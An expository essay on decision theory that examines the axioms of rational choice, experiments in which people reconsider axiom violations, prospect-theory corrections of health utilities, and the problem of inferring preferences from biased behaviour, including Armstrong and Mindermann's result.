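Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, propose that a choice that violates an axiom, or principle of rational choice, is a mistake if the person would not stand by it after understanding the axiom and what it implies. Many decision theorists think instead that everyone should follow certain axioms, whether or not they agree with them. These theorists need arguments for the axioms, because experiments can show only whether people want to follow them.

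### What each model implies about rationality

Acting on a context-free utility means accepting three axioms. Completeness requires a person, given any two options, to prefer one or be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Context-independence requires the ranking of two options to stay the same regardless of what other options are available or how the two are described.

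When the options are risky, expected utility theory adds a fourth axiom, independence. Someone who prefers gamble p to gamble q should also prefer a coin flip between p and r to a coin flip between q and r, because the chance of getting r is the same either way. A context-free utility doesn't need this axiom, since an analyst could assign a single number to each gamble as a whole.

Each psychological model drops at least one axiom on this list. Prospect theory drops independence, and also context-independence when the wording changes the reference point. A neural network that scores the whole choice set drops context-independence, and a general preference model that allows cycles drops transitivity. An analyst can use any of these models for prediction and still accept the axioms, as Bleichrodt and colleagues do with prospect theory. An analyst who acts on the values the model assigns is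 treating departures from the axioms as preferences that deserve respect.

### Completeness

Having to choose between two options isn't the same as having a preference between them. The usual argument for completeness is that people have to choose something and a ranking with gaps gives no guidance where the gaps are, but this doesn't show that people have complete rankings. Suppose someone can't decide between a teaching job at $50,000 and a place in an orchestra. If they were exactly indifferent, raising the teaching salary by $500 would make them choose teaching. For many people it wouldn't, which suggests that they have no ranking of the two careers.

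Defenders of completeness reply that such a person can lose money. Suppose the person has the teaching job at $50,500 and swaps it for the orchestra, which they don't consider worse. If they then swap the orchestra for the teaching job at $50,000, which they don't consider worse either, they end up in the same job earning $500 a year less.

They can avoid this loss without filling the gap in their ranking. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has suggested a rule of never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down. Under this rule, the person would refuse the second swap and stay in the orchestra, because they had already given up $50,500. Incomplete preferences therefore need not be exploitable. But the choice between the orchestra and teaching at $50,000 now depends on earlier offers, so a context-free utility can't describe it. An analyst who treated all context-dependence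 as error would wrongly count this sensible choice as a mistake.

### Transitivity and the money pump

The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers a mug to a pen, a pen to a chocolate bar, and a chocolate bar to a mug, and would pay up to $2 to exchange any of these for the one they prefer to it. They start with the chocolate bar. A trader offers them the pen for the chocolate bar and $1, then the mug for the pen and $1, then the chocolate bar for the mug and $1. They accept each time and end up with the same chocolate bar and $3 less.

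A common reply is that a sensible person would foresee this. Once they have the pen, they can predict that taking the mug will lead them to swap it for the chocolate bar, for another $2 in total. They prefer the pen to the chocolate bar, so they keep the pen, having paid $1 for something they like better than what they started with.

This reply assumes that refusing an offer ends the trading. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz showed that foresight doesn't help if the trader returns for all three rounds even after a refusal. In the last round, the person will swap whatever they have for the item they prefer to it. In the second round, accepting will therefore leave them two steps further around the cycle at the end, and refusing will leave them one step further. They prefer the item two steps away, so they accept. In the first round, accepting will leave them with the chocolate bar again,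 and refusing will leave them with the mug. They prefer the chocolate bar, so they accept and lose $3 despite foreseeing the loss.

A person could still avoid the loss by deciding in advance to refuse all trades and sticking to that decision. Critics also point out that few people ever meet such a trader, and that the possible loss shows that cyclic preferences are risky to act on, not that any one of them is wrong. The pump also works only on a person who has all three preferences at once, so there may be nobody to exploit when a cycle appears only in answers pooled from different people.

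Some preference cycles have reasons behind them. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three gambles whose payoffs all depend on the same random draw.

| | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble X | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Gamble Y | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Gamble Z | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who hates regret might choose Y over X, to avoid getting €5 when they could have had €14. They might choose Z over Y, to avoid getting €3 instead of €9, and X over Z, to avoid getting €9 instead of €24. When Loomes, Starmer and Sugden gave 100 people these choices in 1991, with amounts half as large, in pounds, 21 of them made all three choices, which form a cycle. Whether they were irrational depends on whether a reasonable person may take regret into account.

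### Independence and the Allais paradox

The most famous dispute about independence began over lunch at a symposium in Paris in May 1952. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, recount how the French economist Maurice Allais presented two hypothetical choices to the American statistician Leonard Savage, who was developing an axiomatic version of expected utility theory. In the figures that Savage later published, the first choice was between these gambles:

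- Gamble 1: $500,000 for certain.
- Gamble 2: a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing.

The second choice was between these:

- Gamble 3: an 11 percent chance of $500,000, and otherwise nothing.
- Gamble 4: a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, and otherwise nothing.

Savage chose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, as many people do. No assignment of utilities makes both choices maximize expected utility. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means u($500,000) is greater than 0.10 × u($2,500,000) + 0.89 × u($500,000). Subtracting 0.89 × u($500,000) from both sides shows that 0.11 × u($500,000) is greater than 0.10 × u($2,500,000). But preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means 0.11 × u($500,000) is less than 0.10 × u($2,500,000).

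Savage then imagined a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, and wrote out what each gamble would pay for each ticket.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage reasoned that tickets 12 to 100 shouldn't affect his choice within either pair, because they pay the same whichever gamble he chooses. This is the sure-thing principle, his form of independence. On tickets 1 to 11, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. Savage decided that if he knew the ticket was one of these, he would take the certain $500,000. He therefore switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error", although he was still attracted to his first answers.

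Allais thought the original choices were reasonable. Someone who takes Gamble 2 and draws ticket 1 has given up a guaranteed $500,000 and got nothing, which would be a bitter disappointment. Someone who takes Gamble 4 and wins nothing would most likely have won nothing with Gamble 3 either. So the prize on tickets 12 to 100 can matter even though it is the same in Gambles 1 and 2, because it changes how losing on ticket 1 feels.

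The axiom alone didn't determine which choice Savage should change, since he could also have become consistent by switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. He needed a further judgment about what he would want if the ticket was between 1 and 11. Dietrich and colleagues defend this as reasoning that a person can carry out, but deny that it justifies the practice of economists who correct other people's supposed errors. One could also object that the ticket table is just another frame. If Savage's first answers depended on how Allais described the gambles, his later answer may depend on how he described them to himself. The later answer has the advantage that he gave it after seeing both descriptions.

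### Context-independence and the last apple

The argument for context-independence is that an option you don't take shouldn't affect the merits of the others. In a joke attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, a diner chooses apple pie over blueberry. When the waitress adds that there is also cherry, he switches to blueberry.

The economist Amartya Sen answered with examples in which such a switch makes sense. A dinner guest who sees one apple left in the bowl politely takes nothing, but would take an apple if there were two. This is the same pattern as in the joke, but the guest has a good reason for it. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The offer of cocaine changes the decision about tea because it reveals something about the host.

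A defender of the axiom can say that taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different options. The guest then has a stable ranking: one of two apples is best, then no apple, then the last apple. Michael Bacharach, an economist who studied framing, pointed out that theorists decide which options count as the same, and the chooser may see them differently. The guest may therefore only appear to violate the axiom.

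But if every change of context creates a new option, nobody can ever violate context-independence, so the axiom can't identify mistakes. The diner in the joke is consistent, because blueberry pie when cherry is available is a different option from blueberry pie when it isn't. The regretful person's cycle also disappears, because €5 after passing up €14 is a different outcome from €5 after passing up €9. Defining options this way also makes the utility function useless for prediction, because what an analyst learns in one context no longer applies to another. With 100 options shown three at a time, each option appears in 4,851 different sets, so the analyst would have to estimate 485,100 utilities instead of 100.

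The philosopher John Broome proposed limiting redescription by treating two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one of them. Good manners make it rational to avoid taking the last apple, so taking it is a different outcome from taking one of two. The presence of cherry pie doesn't justify the diner's switch, so the diner is still inconsistent. This rule gives sensible verdicts, but before applying the axiom, somebody must judge which features of the context matter, such as already owning a mug.

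### Context effects with a fixed utility

*Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes et al., 2016) argues that context effects can arise even when a person's utility never changes. It considers someone who wants the gamble with the highest expected value but can't calculate it exactly. This person has a rough estimate of each gamble's value and also makes rough comparisons, such as which gamble has the larger prize. Howes and colleagues show that combining these estimates and comparisons in the best possible way produces the attraction, compromise and similarity effects.

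A simpler example shows why a decoy can be informative. Suppose someone has no idea whether A or B is better, but can see that A is better than a third option, D. Before that comparison, all six rankings of the three options were equally likely. Three of them put A above D: A, B, D; A, D, B; and B, A, D. In two of these three, A is also better than B. The person should therefore choose A, which has a two-thirds chance of being better than B, compared with one-half without D.

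If people choose in this way, the analyst can accept both context-free utility and context-dependent choice, because only people's evidence about their utility depends on the context. The account also fits the claim by Huber, Payne and Puto that decoys have little effect when a person clearly prefers one of the original options, since someone who already knows which option they prefer learns nothing useful from the decoy.

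But the inference is sound only if D wasn't added to make A look better. A shop that wants to sell A can put something worse beside it whatever A is worth, and experimenters choose decoys the same way. In these cases, a habit that usually helps people would mislead them, and they might well want to correct their choice. The argument also doesn't cover every context effect. The two descriptions of the lung cancer treatments gave the same survival rates, so neither gave respondents better evidence about which treatment to choose. And although an ideal chooser with noisy information would be swayed by decoys, real people may be swayed for other reasons.

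### Arguing with people about their choices

The arguments don't settle the matter, so some researchers have asked people whether they consider their own behaviour rational. The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed this in 2010, and Herweg and colleagues say only a handful of experiments have tried to do it since. Gilboa considers behaviour rational for a person if they don't wish to change it after seeing it analysed. An axiom passes this test if people change their choices after a theorist explains it to them.

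Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had already run such a test in 1974. They gave 29 people hypothetical choices like Allais's, then showed them an argument against whatever they had chosen and asked them to choose again. Violating the sure-thing principle remained the most common pattern. Herweg and colleagues note that Humphrey and Kruse (2024) supported this finding in an experiment that met modern standards, with real payments and a larger sample.

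Humphrey and Kruse tested 147 people. The 60 who initially violated the principle read Savage's argument, and the 87 who respected it read Allais's. Afterwards, 32 of the 60 switched to respecting the principle and 33 of the 87 switched to violating it, so the total number of violations barely changed, from 60 to 61. At first, the violations were split about evenly between Allais's pattern and the opposite one, but after the arguments, 50 of the 61 followed Allais's pattern.

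Humphrey and Kruse conclude that Allais was right to call such choices reasonable, but the experiment gives little reason to think his argument is more convincing than Savage's. Allais's argument persuaded 31 of its 87 readers, or 36 percent, while Savage's persuaded 53 percent. More people moved towards Allais's pattern than away from it, but more people had also read his argument. The experiment does show that many people will accept a good argument for either side, so an experimenter who presented only Savage's case would have found far more apparent mistakes than one who presented only Allais's.

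### Letting people choose the rules

Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. They avoided arguing with participants and showed each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown gambles with prizes of up to $30. Participants could let the rule determine their choices or choose for themselves, and either decision could affect their pay.

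Six of the rules were axioms. Besides transitivity and independence, they included:

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if you choose p from p, q and r, you also choose p from p and q. This is a version of Luce's condition for definite choices instead of odds.
- Dominance: choose the gamble with the better chance of reaching any given amount.
- Branch independence: if two gambles share a possible outcome, replacing it with another shared outcome doesn't change your choice between them.
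- Consistency: if you choose p over q once, you always do.

Another six rules were controls, each prescribing the opposite of one axiom. For example, the opposite of transitivity was that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. If people were endorsing rules just to please the experimenter or save effort, they should have endorsed the controls too. On average, participants endorsed an axiom about 85 percent of the time and a control about 11 percent. Sixty percent of participants endorsed all six axioms.

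The researchers then gave participants choices designed to provoke violations. Endorsing an axiom didn't make people more likely to follow it. They violated axioms they had endorsed 30 percent of the time and axioms they had not endorsed 24 percent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Finally, each participant saw every conflict between an axiom they had endorsed and their choices. They could drop the axiom, change the choices, do both or do neither.

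The table shows the percentage of conflicts that participants resolved in each way. The last column shows how often people who had endorsed the opposite rule changed their choices to fit that rule. The rows don't add up to 100 because a few people made other changes.

| Axiom | Kept both | Dropped the axiom | Changed choices to fit | Changed choices to fit the opposite rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
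| Irrelevant alternatives | 19 | 2 | 78 | 14 |
| Transitivity | 17 | 5 | 66 | 0 |
| Consistency | 13 | 0 | 79 | 43 |
| Branch independence | 41 | 0 | 55 | 25 |
| Independence | 47 | 16 | 34 | 24 |
| Dominance | 49 | 21 | 29 | 44 |

The first row, on irrelevant alternatives, is the most relevant to context effects. Three of its four questions tested the attraction effect and the fourth tested the compromise effect, according to Nielsen and Rehbeck's online appendix. In one attraction question, participants chose between a 40 percent chance of $6 and a 20 percent chance of $10, with and without a decoy offering a 20 percent chance of $7. Participants who had endorsed the axiom treated most of these context effects as mistakes. They changed their choices to fit the axiom in 41 of 52 conflicts involving decoys and in 8 of 11 involving a compromise option.

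Someone can endorse this rule for small private gambles without being committed to following it elsewhere. Sen's polite guest could use it to choose among gambles and still decline the last apple. The participants knew that the circles stood only for money, so neither manners nor information about a host could have been a reason for them to reject the rule.

### Whether people revise under pressure

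People may change their choices because they think the experimenter expects it, or because being inconsistent is embarrassing. The control rules help measure this pressure, since the experimenter treated conflicts with them the same way. When participants restored consistency, they did so by changing their choices 79 percent of the time in conflicts with an axiom, but only 36 percent of the time in conflicts with a control rule. So pressure, confusion or a general liking for rules probably accounts for some of the revisions but not all.

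The comparison is less favourable for independence, which Nielsen and Rehbeck tested in a second experiment with 500 people online. Participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31 percent of conflicts, the same rate at which they changed them to fit its opposite. People with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices twice as often as they dropped the axiom, while people with above-average scores did both about equally often. If changing one's choices to fit independence were a sign of insight, one would expect the higher scorers to favour it more.

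Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time, giving each person's record on an axiom equal weight so that people with many violations didn't dominate the result. People changed their choices significantly more often to fit the axiom than to fit its opposite, which served as a control, only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. This weakens the general claim that people see violations of standard axioms as mistakes. It is weaker evidence that people don't see violations of the other axioms as mistakes, because there were few cases of someone endorsing and violating a control, with only 7 for consistency and 8 for branch independence.

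Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives, with 451 participants. They changed most of the gambles because Nielsen and Rehbeck had compared one choice between two gambles with several choices among three, so a single careless answer could produce several violations. The new experiment reproduced the main result. People who had endorsed and violated the axiom corrected 21 percent of their violations on average, compared with 7 percent of violations of its opposite.

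But these figures are much lower than in the laboratory. Even for the axiom that had done best, people left most violations uncorrected. Endorsement also looked less meaningful, since 78 percent endorsed the axiom and 51 percent endorsed its opposite. Many participants must therefore have endorsed both, although the two rules always disagree. Inattention among online participants could explain this, but it could also explain why they left so many violations uncorrected.

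Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, checked in another way for pressure to change answers. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, then showed them pairs of their own answers. The students said whether it made sense to choose the same in both cases or differently, and could change their answers. About half the pairs were already consistent. The 237 students who returned for a second session weeks later revised 46 percent of inconsistent pairs and only 1.9 percent of consistent ones. By the end, the share of possible inconsistencies that occurred had fallen from 22.4 to 8.4 percent.

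The consistent pairs show that students weren't changing answers at random whenever they had the chance. These pairs don't rule out pressure to be consistent, because students whose answers already matched had nothing to fix. Better evidence against such pressure is that students kept violating one principle by comparing outcomes with what might have happened instead. These violations did not become less common over repeated rounds of reconsideration. If students had simply been complying, they should have come to follow this principle too. Their resistance also suggests that some dependence on a reference point remains after reflection.

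### People who keep their choices

Gilboa's test treats an unchanged choice as rational for the person who made it. But someone may keep a choice because they are tired, don't understand the axiom or don't think the difference is worth the effort. Nielsen and Rehbeck's results for dominance suggest that this happens often. One gamble paid $9.75 with a 90 percent chance, $1.50 with a 5 percent chance and $1.25 with a 5 percent chance. The other paid $9.75 with an 85 percent chance, $9 with a 5 percent chance and $1.25 with a 10 percent chance. The first is at least as likely as the second to pay any given amount or more, and it pays 5 cents more on average.

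Among people who had endorsed dominance, 59 chose the worse gamble, and 27 of them later kept both the rule and the choice. There is no obvious considered reason to keep both, so inattention or the tiny difference in value is a more likely explanation. Fatigue may also play a part. In a version of the experiment where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33 percent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65 percent at the last.

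An earlier version of the paper by Herweg and colleagues, published in 2024, asks whether people who violate axioms would rather delegate their choices to someone who chooses rationally. Both versions report the same experiment, which adapts Nielsen and Rehbeck's design. The researchers removed the control rules, because absurd rules might make the axioms look better by comparison. They called the axioms "choice assistants", used gambles that gave people a reason to fear regret, and let everyone, including people who hadn't endorsed the axiom, reconsider all their choices.

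Endorsement was lower than in Ohio, ranging from 83 percent for dominance to 40 percent for branch independence. The experiments differed in too many ways to show that the missing controls caused the difference. If the missing controls did cause it, people's support for the axioms of rational choice itself depends on the other options offered.

Herweg and colleagues call a violation of an axiom a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and changing their choices to fit it. They call it intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still violating it. Their main analysis covers 237 people and four axioms, or 948 cases. In 561 of these, the person never violated the axiom. Another 240 met one of the two definitions, and 167 of those, about 70 percent, were intentional. The headline figure of 52 percent is the share of people who intentionally violated at least one axiom,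 counting only those the researchers could classify, who were fewer than half of the participants. That share is 55 people, or 23 percent of all participants.

These definitions also treat inaction unequally. Someone who violated an axiom they hadn't endorsed and then changed nothing counts as violating it intentionally, while a person counts as having made a mistake only if they changed their choices. In about 90 percent of cases, people left their decision about the axiom as it was, so the method may be counting many indifferent or tired people as principled objectors. Some people also decline to let a rule choose for them because they like to make their own decisions, not because they reject the rule.

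When Herweg and colleagues counted only people who had endorsed the axiom at the start, the share of clear cases that were intentional fell from 45 to 13 percent for dominance, from 73 to 43 percent for transitivity and from 91 to 63 percent for branch independence. Neither count is neutral, because including everyone makes it easy to find intentional violations, while counting only endorsers removes the people most likely to object to the axiom.

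Some violations depended on the format of the questions. In the main experiment, 52 percent of participants violated dominance at least once. When 112 other people saw the same gambles as simple lists of prizes in increasing order, none of them did. Participants in the main experiment could see what each gamble would pay on the same draw, so some may have chosen the worse gamble to avoid regret. Others may not have noticed that it was worse. For the other three axioms, most of the clear violations remained intentional in the simpler format.

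### Which choice was wrong

Even a sincere revision doesn't always mean that the earlier choice was an error. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants said the choices that conflicted with the rule had been the hardest to make, and changed them all to follow the rule. This person may have had no preference until the rule helped them form one. For the consistency questions, Nielsen and Rehbeck asked twice about pairs of gambles that people tend to find about equally good. Switching between two equally good gambles isn't necessarily a mistake, but in 79 percent of the conflicts people changed a choice so that their two answers matched.

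Even when someone violates an axiom by mistake, the violation doesn't show which preference was mistaken. Dietrich and colleagues note that if someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, an economist who wants to correct the cycle has to know which of the three preferences to change. That requires evidence that something went wrong in forming that particular preference. Letting people revise their own choices avoids this problem for the people in the experiment, but an analyst who wants to correct other people's choices needs to know which way people usually err.

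Benjamin and colleagues looked for a consistent direction in the students' errors by fitting an expected utility model to their answers before and after reconsideration. The estimated variance of the errors fell by 70 percent, while average risk aversion showed no systematic change, as one would expect if most of the errors were random. In that case, averaging many unrevised answers would have given roughly the same result as reconsideration. However, the estimates of average risk aversion were too imprecise to rule out a moderate bias that the students shared.

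## Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

An analyst who knows which way people usually err can try to correct for their errors by using a psychological model to infer a context-free utility from their choices. But the inferred utility depends on the psychological model, and choices alone can't show whether that model is right.

### Correcting a client's answers

The probability-equivalence method is a common way to measure how bad an illness is for someone. A client compares the certainty of living with the illness to a treatment that will either restore full health or cause death. The client then names the chance of success at which the two options are equally attractive. Suppose the client says 90 percent. If full health has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, then under expected utility theory the treatment has a utility of 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90, so living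 with the illness must also have a utility of 0.90.

To correct such answers with prospect theory, Bleichrodt and colleagues assume that the client takes the certain outcome as the reference point. If the illness has a utility of U, full health is then a gain of 1 − U and death is a loss of U. The client is indifferent when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

w⁺(p) × (1 − U) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × U.

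Here p is the chance of success, w⁺ and w⁻ are the decision weights for gains and losses, and λ is loss aversion. Solving for U gives the formula that appears in Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*:

U = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p)).

With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, a 90 percent chance of a gain has a weight of 0.712, a 10 percent chance of a loss has a weight of 0.170, and the loss aversion coefficient λ is 2.25. The utility is therefore 0.712 / (0.712 + 2.25 × 0.170), or 0.65. Correcting only for loss aversion would give 0.80, and correcting only for the probability weights would give 0.81.

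In the certainty-equivalence method, analysts fix the chance of success and ask which certain outcome is as good as the gamble. People answering seem to use the worst outcome as their reference point, so they see no losses, and the correction is just U = w⁺(p). The two corrections together explain why the methods disagree. For an outcome with a corrected utility of 0.29, a client with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters would name a 50 percent chance in the first method. In the second, the same client would name that outcome as the equal of a gamble with a 25 percent chance of success. An analyst who assumed expected utility would record a utility of 0.50 from the first method and 0.25 from the second.

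Gaps of this size occur in practice. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk* (Bleichrodt et al., 2007) cites a study in which the utility of a single health state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80 under expected utility, depending on the method. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) tested their proposal on data from 48 people who answered both kinds of question, some starting with one kind and some with the other. The corrections that closed the gap used prospect theory's existing estimates of the biases, so they weren't chosen just to make the gap close.

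The 2005 follow-up shows where the correction is useful. Sixty-five economics students in Murcia valued two health states by five methods, in sessions at least a week apart. When one option was certain, prospect theory was more consistent with their answers than expected utility was. When both options were risky, expected utility produced no inconsistencies, and prospect theory didn't improve on it. An analyst may therefore be able to avoid the inconsistencies by asking a client to compare two risky options, which is easier than measuring the client's loss aversion and decision weights.

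For a single client, the corrected utility is less certain than its two decimal places suggest. The same answer of 90 percent gives a utility of 0.74 if the client's loss aversion is 1.5 instead of 2.25, and 0.58 if it is 3. If the client judged outcomes against death instead of the illness, there are no losses to correct for and the utility is 0.71.

The correction can also reverse the analyst's advice. Suppose a surgeon offers an operation with an 80 percent chance of full health and a 20 percent chance of death. The client should refuse if the illness has a utility of 0.90, but accept if it has the corrected utility of 0.65. Yet this client has said that the operation would need a 90 percent chance of success, and would presumably refuse it. The corrected advice is better only if the client's extra caution is a mistake.

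Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend corrected utilities only as a fallback, for when the analyst can't hold an interactive session to sort out the biases with the client. *Merely Means Paternalist* (2023) rejects even this fallback, while granting for the sake of argument that expected utility is the right standard, that prospect theory describes people correctly, and that some paternalism about means is acceptable. The paper questions whether corrected utilities measure what their proponents intend. It also objects that the method makes people risk-neutral, since the analyst multiplies each corrected utility by its plain probability. A client who especially wants to avoid the worst outcome can express this only through answers that the analyst then corrects.

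### One choice, two opposite preferences

The correction starts from a known psychological model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without such a model. They divide a person into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour and must infer both parts from it.

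Suppose someone takes a pen instead of a chocolate bar. They may prefer the pen and choose what they prefer, or they may prefer the chocolate and always choose what they like less. Both explanations predict this choice. If the second explanation reverses every preference in the first, the two also predict the same choices in every other case. Any explanation of a person's choices has a counterpart like this, which reverses both what the person wants and how they act on it.

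Armstrong and Mindermann prove the more general result that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. For any reward function, the person could have a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour regardless. This problem is worse than the arbitrary constant in a context-free utility, because the constant doesn't affect the ranking. Collecting more choices doesn't help, because the problem remains even when the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation.

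The Bradley–Terry model has the same symmetry. Some versions multiply the difference in utility by a number β, which measures how reliably people choose the better option:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B)))).

A wins 70 percent of the time if β is 1 and A's utility is 0.85 higher than B's, or if β is −1 and A's utility is 0.85 lower. Developers rule out the second case by requiring β to be positive. This is a sensible assumption about people, but no set of comparisons could establish it.

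Opposite wants can explain the same ordinary choice, even if we don't assume that the person always picks what they like less. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob has both of the remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and the better hand wins. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds are against Bob having both tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and expect to lose because he has been so confident. These goals are opposites, but both ways of judging Bob's hand are reasonable.

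This ignorance can lead a system that acts on people's behalf to serve them badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the system does, some compatible reward function makes its regret (how much worse it does than the best it could have done) at least half of the worst possible. If the pen is worth 1 and the chocolate −1, or the reverse, handing over the wrong one gives a regret of 2. A system that can't tell which is right can flip a coin, which reduces the expected regret to 1 in either case, but it can't do better than that in both.

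### Why the simplest explanation isn't enough

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simpler explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit their data, doesn't help separate what people want from the mistakes they make. A person who wants the pen and takes it does seem simpler than one who wants chocolate and perversely takes the pen, but their finding applies when the simplicity of an explanation is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

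Any explanation that fits has to reproduce everything the person does, so its program can't be much shorter than one that just generates the behaviour. Adding a line or two to that program turns it into a useless explanation, such as that the person wants nothing and acts this way anyway, so the useless explanations are among the simplest available. Reversing a sensible explanation takes only two minus signs, one on the wants and one on the planner, so the reversed version is about as simple as the original.

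These results hold for any programming language in which such small additions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the useless ones. They argue mainly that a sensible explanation has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In an experiment they mention, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. A sensible explanation would have to include the reason for this difference and its size. The conjecture is plausible, but even if it is false, the reversed explanation is still a problem, because we can't use simplicity to choose between it and the original.

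Choosing between explanations that fit people's choices equally well requires an assumption about people that doesn't come from those choices. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a normative assumption, because it specifies what counts as approximately rational behaviour or which wants are likely. The table shows four explanations for the choice of the pen and, for each of the last three, an assumption that would exclude it.

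| What the person wants | How the person chooses | Assumption that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| The pen | Usually picks what they want | None of these |
| The chocolate | Picks what they want less | People get what they want more often than chance |
| Nothing in particular | Takes the pen regardless | People's choices respond to their wants |
| To do exactly what they did | Never makes a mistake | People sometimes fail to get what they want |

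These assumptions are weak enough for almost everyone to accept, but they don't determine whether the client with the illness has a utility of 0.90 or 0.65. To work that out, an analyst needs either to assume something about the particular bias, such as its form and size, or to already know what people want in some cases and measure their errors there.

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions, which a machine could perhaps be given. Asking people to assess themselves is not fully reliable, because their answers change with culture, the order of the questions and the arguments they have just heard. An observer who could read Alice's reasoning as a program, instead of only watching her behaviour, could in principle see whether she relied on the odds or on Bob's manner. But the observer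 would first have to know what each part of the program stood for, and nobody knows this for a human brain.

### Learning from people with known biases

Most attempts at the problem assume a particular kind of bias. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) used hyperbolic discounting, in which people multiply the value of a reward d days away by a factor such as 1/(1 + d). Under this rule, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth $55 today. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 today and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when day 30 comes.

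Evans and colleagues give the example of two people looking for lunch in a small town. Alice heads for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and ends up eating donuts. An observer who assumes that people act on their wants, apart from random error, can't easily explain this, because a person who wanted donuts could have gone to a nearer donut shop. They explain it by modeling Alice as a naive planner, who doesn't foresee that the donuts will be more tempting up close. Beth has the same wants but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

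The program considers many possible people, each with their own utilities, beliefs, strength of discounting, amount of random error and ability to foresee temptation. It calculates how likely each person would be to take the observed route, and raises or lowers their probability accordingly. In one test, the person ate at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe, while a version that did not model temptation inferred that they preferred donuts.

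A probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than even, and it rises if the program starts with a lower probability of large random errors. Evans and colleagues also left people who always pick what they like less out of the program's possible explanations. The program treats utility before discounting as what a person really wants, so it counts Alice's plan as her preference and her lunch as a lapse. Someone who thinks Alice just enjoys donuts when she smells them would interpret the same walk differently.

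Evans and colleagues defended their assumptions by comparing them with other people's judgments. They showed 120 people one of the two walks and asked how plausible various explanations were. People rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation for Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the most plausible for Beth's. These people had already watched the walker go to the cafe twice, so they had good evidence of the walker's preference before they explained the route. The result shows that people recognise temptation when they know what someone wants, which is easier than inferring the preference and the temptation at once.

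Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the feasibility of learning, rather than assuming, human biases for reward inference*, trained a neural network to imitate the planner, to avoid choosing a bias in advance. This required either some tasks in which the researchers already knew the person's goal, or an assumption that the person was close to rational. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less well than an exact calculation, and more accuracy was lost this way than was gained by learning the bias.

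An irrational person can reveal more about their goal than a perfectly rational person does if the observer models their bias correctly, as Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) showed in *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference*. Alice's walk shows how. Suppose donuts are worth 10 to her, and she discounts by 1/(1 + d) for a meal d steps away. At the start, the donut shop is 3 steps away and the cafe is 5. She heads for the cafe, so its value divided by 6 must exceed 10/4, which makes it worth more than 15. When the donut shop is 1 step away and the cafe is 3, she gives in and goes for donuts, so the cafe's value divided by 4 must be less than 10/2, which makes it worth less than 20. A person who didn't discount and walked straight to the cafe would have shown only that it was worth more than 10.

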